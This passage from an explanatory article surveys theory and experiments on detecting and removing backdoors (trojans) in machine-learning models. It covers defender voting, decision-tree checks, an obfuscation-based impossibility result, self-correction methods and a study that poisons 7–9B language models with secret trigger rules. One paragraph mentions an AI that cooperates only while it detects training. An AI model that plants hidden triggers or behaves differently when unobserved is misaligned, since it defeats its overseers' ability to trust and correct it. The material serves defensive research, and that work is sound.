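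The defender's method is to predict what the honest function would say about the input. Suppose d = 10 and ε = 1/10,000. For one vote, the defender draws 2,000 random inputs, labels them with the function under suspicion, and uses only these labels to predict the label of the input in question. If the function is trojaned, the vote can go wrong in two ways:

- The sample may contain an input on which f and f* disagree. The probability is at most 2,000 × 1/10,000 = 20%.
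- The prediction may be wrong even though all the labels are honest. A known prediction algorithm errs with a probability of at most d/2,001, or about 0.5%.

A single vote therefore fails at most 20.5% of the time. The defender repeats the procedure with new samples and rejects the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the suspicious function's label for it. With 2,000 votes, the chance that bad samples spoil a quarter of them is below 0.005%. A larger sample would make each prediction more accurate but would also be more likely to include a corrupted label.

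Voting doesn't remove the second kind of error, because the 0.5% is an average over inputs and the algorithm might fail every time on a difficult one. The proof allows for this with a failure probability of 2% for trojaned pairs and 1% for honest ones, so the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. The average applies to x* only because x* is drawn at random from D. An attacker who could choose the trigger would choose a difficult input.

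For the upper limit, the attacker uses a shattered set, which is a set of inputs that can be given any combination of labels. The attacker can therefore change the label of x* without changing any other label in the set. The defender can't tell whether the original label was 0 or 1, because either is consistent with the labels of the other inputs.

### What a defender can compute in reasonable time

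The prediction algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that the defence can be efficient if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a function that is nearly always right. If ε is small enough, the defender can use this learning algorithm for the votes instead.

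Some classes of functions can be defended even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. One example is a class of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of the inputs. The attacker therefore has no trojaned function close enough to the honest one, so the defender can accept every function. The example is contrived, and its proof assumes that all programs can query a shared source of random answers.

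Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after ten different questions receives 1/1,024 of them. Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves and ε is below one in a million. The defender evaluates the tree once and rejects the input if its leaf receives at most 1/1,000 of all inputs.

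An honest tree has at most 100 such rare leaves, which together receive at most 10% of inputs, so the false alarm rate is at most 10%. The honest and trojaned trees disagree on every input that follows the same path as x* in both trees, so such inputs make up less than one in a million. Their share is also at least the product of the shares of the two leaves that x* reaches. If the honest leaf receives more than 1/1,000 of inputs, the trojaned leaf must therefore receive less than 1/1,000, and the defender rejects x*. The method catches triggers this way at least 90% of the time.

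Polynomial-size circuits, which can express any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length, are too rich a class to defend. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for this class. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can feasibly distinguish two that behave identically. The honest function is a scrambled program whose labels look random. The attacker builds a version that lacks the information needed to compute the label of x*, inserts the wrong label there and scrambles the result. The defender can't tell that the label is wrong, because the correct label would look just as random.

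### How well the game fits a sticker on a sign

The proof doesn't cover stickers. Unlike the trigger in this game, a sticker is the attacker's choice and works on many signs, and signs with the sticker aren't random draws from ordinary photographs. The method might still work, though. A defender could label ordinary sign photographs with the suspicious network, train a new network on those labels and compare the two networks' outputs on each incoming image. If none of the photographs had the sticker, the new network would have no examples of the trojan to learn from. In *BadNets*, the clean detector still classified 82% of signs correctly with the yellow square present. But an attacker could choose a sticker that also fools clean networks, a choice that the game's random draw rules out.

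The numbers are also discouraging for large networks. If a class of networks had a VC dimension of ten million, the proven lower bound would exceed one half only for ε below one in 300 million, and each vote would need at least 60 million labelled images. The impossibility results are equally far from practice, because they let the attacker choose a strange honest function, such as one with random-looking labels, which a buyer of a sign classifier would reject. Real networks lie between these extremes, and the theorems don't determine how well such networks can be defended.

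Christiano and colleagues also use the game as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only while it detects signs of training. They acknowledge that nothing would make the trigger random in that case. They therefore favour methods that examine how a function computes its answer, as the test for decision trees does, over methods that learn a replacement function.

### Removing a trojan without detecting it

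Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues study a setting in which the attacker may choose the input and supply any model that is accurate on average, but does not control the true labels, which must follow a simple rule. The defender tries to give essentially the same answer whether or not the model has a trojan. They compare this to hand washing, which removes germs that nobody can see.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 37 + 25 without entering that sum directly, the user picks a random number, such as 60. The program computes 37 + 60 = 97 and 25 − 60 = 65, then 97 + 65 = 62, the right answer. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, so a fault planted at 37 + 25 doesn't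 affect the final answer.

When labels are close to a linear function of the input, the defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input and extrapolates from the model's labels at those points to estimate the suspicious input's label. If the input is at position 0 on the line and the model gives 11 at position 4 and 15 at position 6, the estimate is 3. The estimate doesn't use the model's own answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. Each point must look like an ordinary random input on its own, so that the attacker can't have corrupted many of them.

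This method loses accuracy because, with n input values, the two points usually lie far from the suspicious input, and small errors in their labels can grow by a factor proportional to n. If the true labels contain only harmless random noise, a refined version reduces this factor to n^0.9. For polynomials of degree d, the defender uses d + 1 points, and the error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d.

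These methods correct one answer at a time. The basic linear method and the polynomial method need only queries to the model. The refined linear method also needs random examples with trustworthy labels, which the defender uses to estimate and subtract any bias the attacker added. Another method produces an entire clean model for Fourier-heavy functions, which include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of many yes-or-no inputs. Such a function is a sum of simple patterns, none with a very small weight. The defender finds the patterns by querying the suspicious model, then estimates their weights from examples with trustworthy labels.

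None of these methods can protect a road-sign classifier yet. The linear and polynomial methods assume that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. Images drawn this way would look like noise, and a classifier's accuracy on photographs guarantees nothing about its behavior on noise. Road-sign labels are also far from a linear function of the pixels. The methods would better suit a model that computes a risk score from a few numerical fields. The approach still works when the attacker chooses the trigger and applies it to many inputs, as long as the model remains accurate enough on average.

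### Trojans planted through labels

The undetectable trojans above require a vendor who controls the weights or the random numbers. Poisoners have less control, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this limits what they can hide. The proof assumes that the rule for which inputs activate the trojan influences training only through the labels of the poisoned data. Training then amounts to learning the rule from examples, so poisoning can't plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A defender with as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule equally well.

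Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the rules applied to sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the first, the trojan activated if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the second, it activated if the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Three further rules came from published attacks on text. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model followed each rule on new inputs and how accurately the defender's model learned it. On both measures, guessing gives 0.5.

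| Rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word statistics | 0.90 | 0.88 |

When the weights were secret, the attacker's models largely memorised their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The rule is too short to be cryptographically secure, so the test shows only that ordinary training failed to learn it.

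Of the models discussed here, this one best fits a poisoning attack that uses a sticker as its trigger, because the attacker chooses the trigger and applies it to many inputs. It doesn't cover attacks such as hidden-trigger poisoning, in which the poisoned images differ from those used after deployment. It also gives the defender correctly labelled triggered inputs, which are usually the hardest thing to get.

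Kaneko measured that difficulty with triggers that required several strings to appear together. The defender used an existing trigger search to propose inputs and labelled them by whether the trojaned model misbehaved. The defender needed no more examples than with correct labels for one or two strings, and roughly three times as many for three to eight. For ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.
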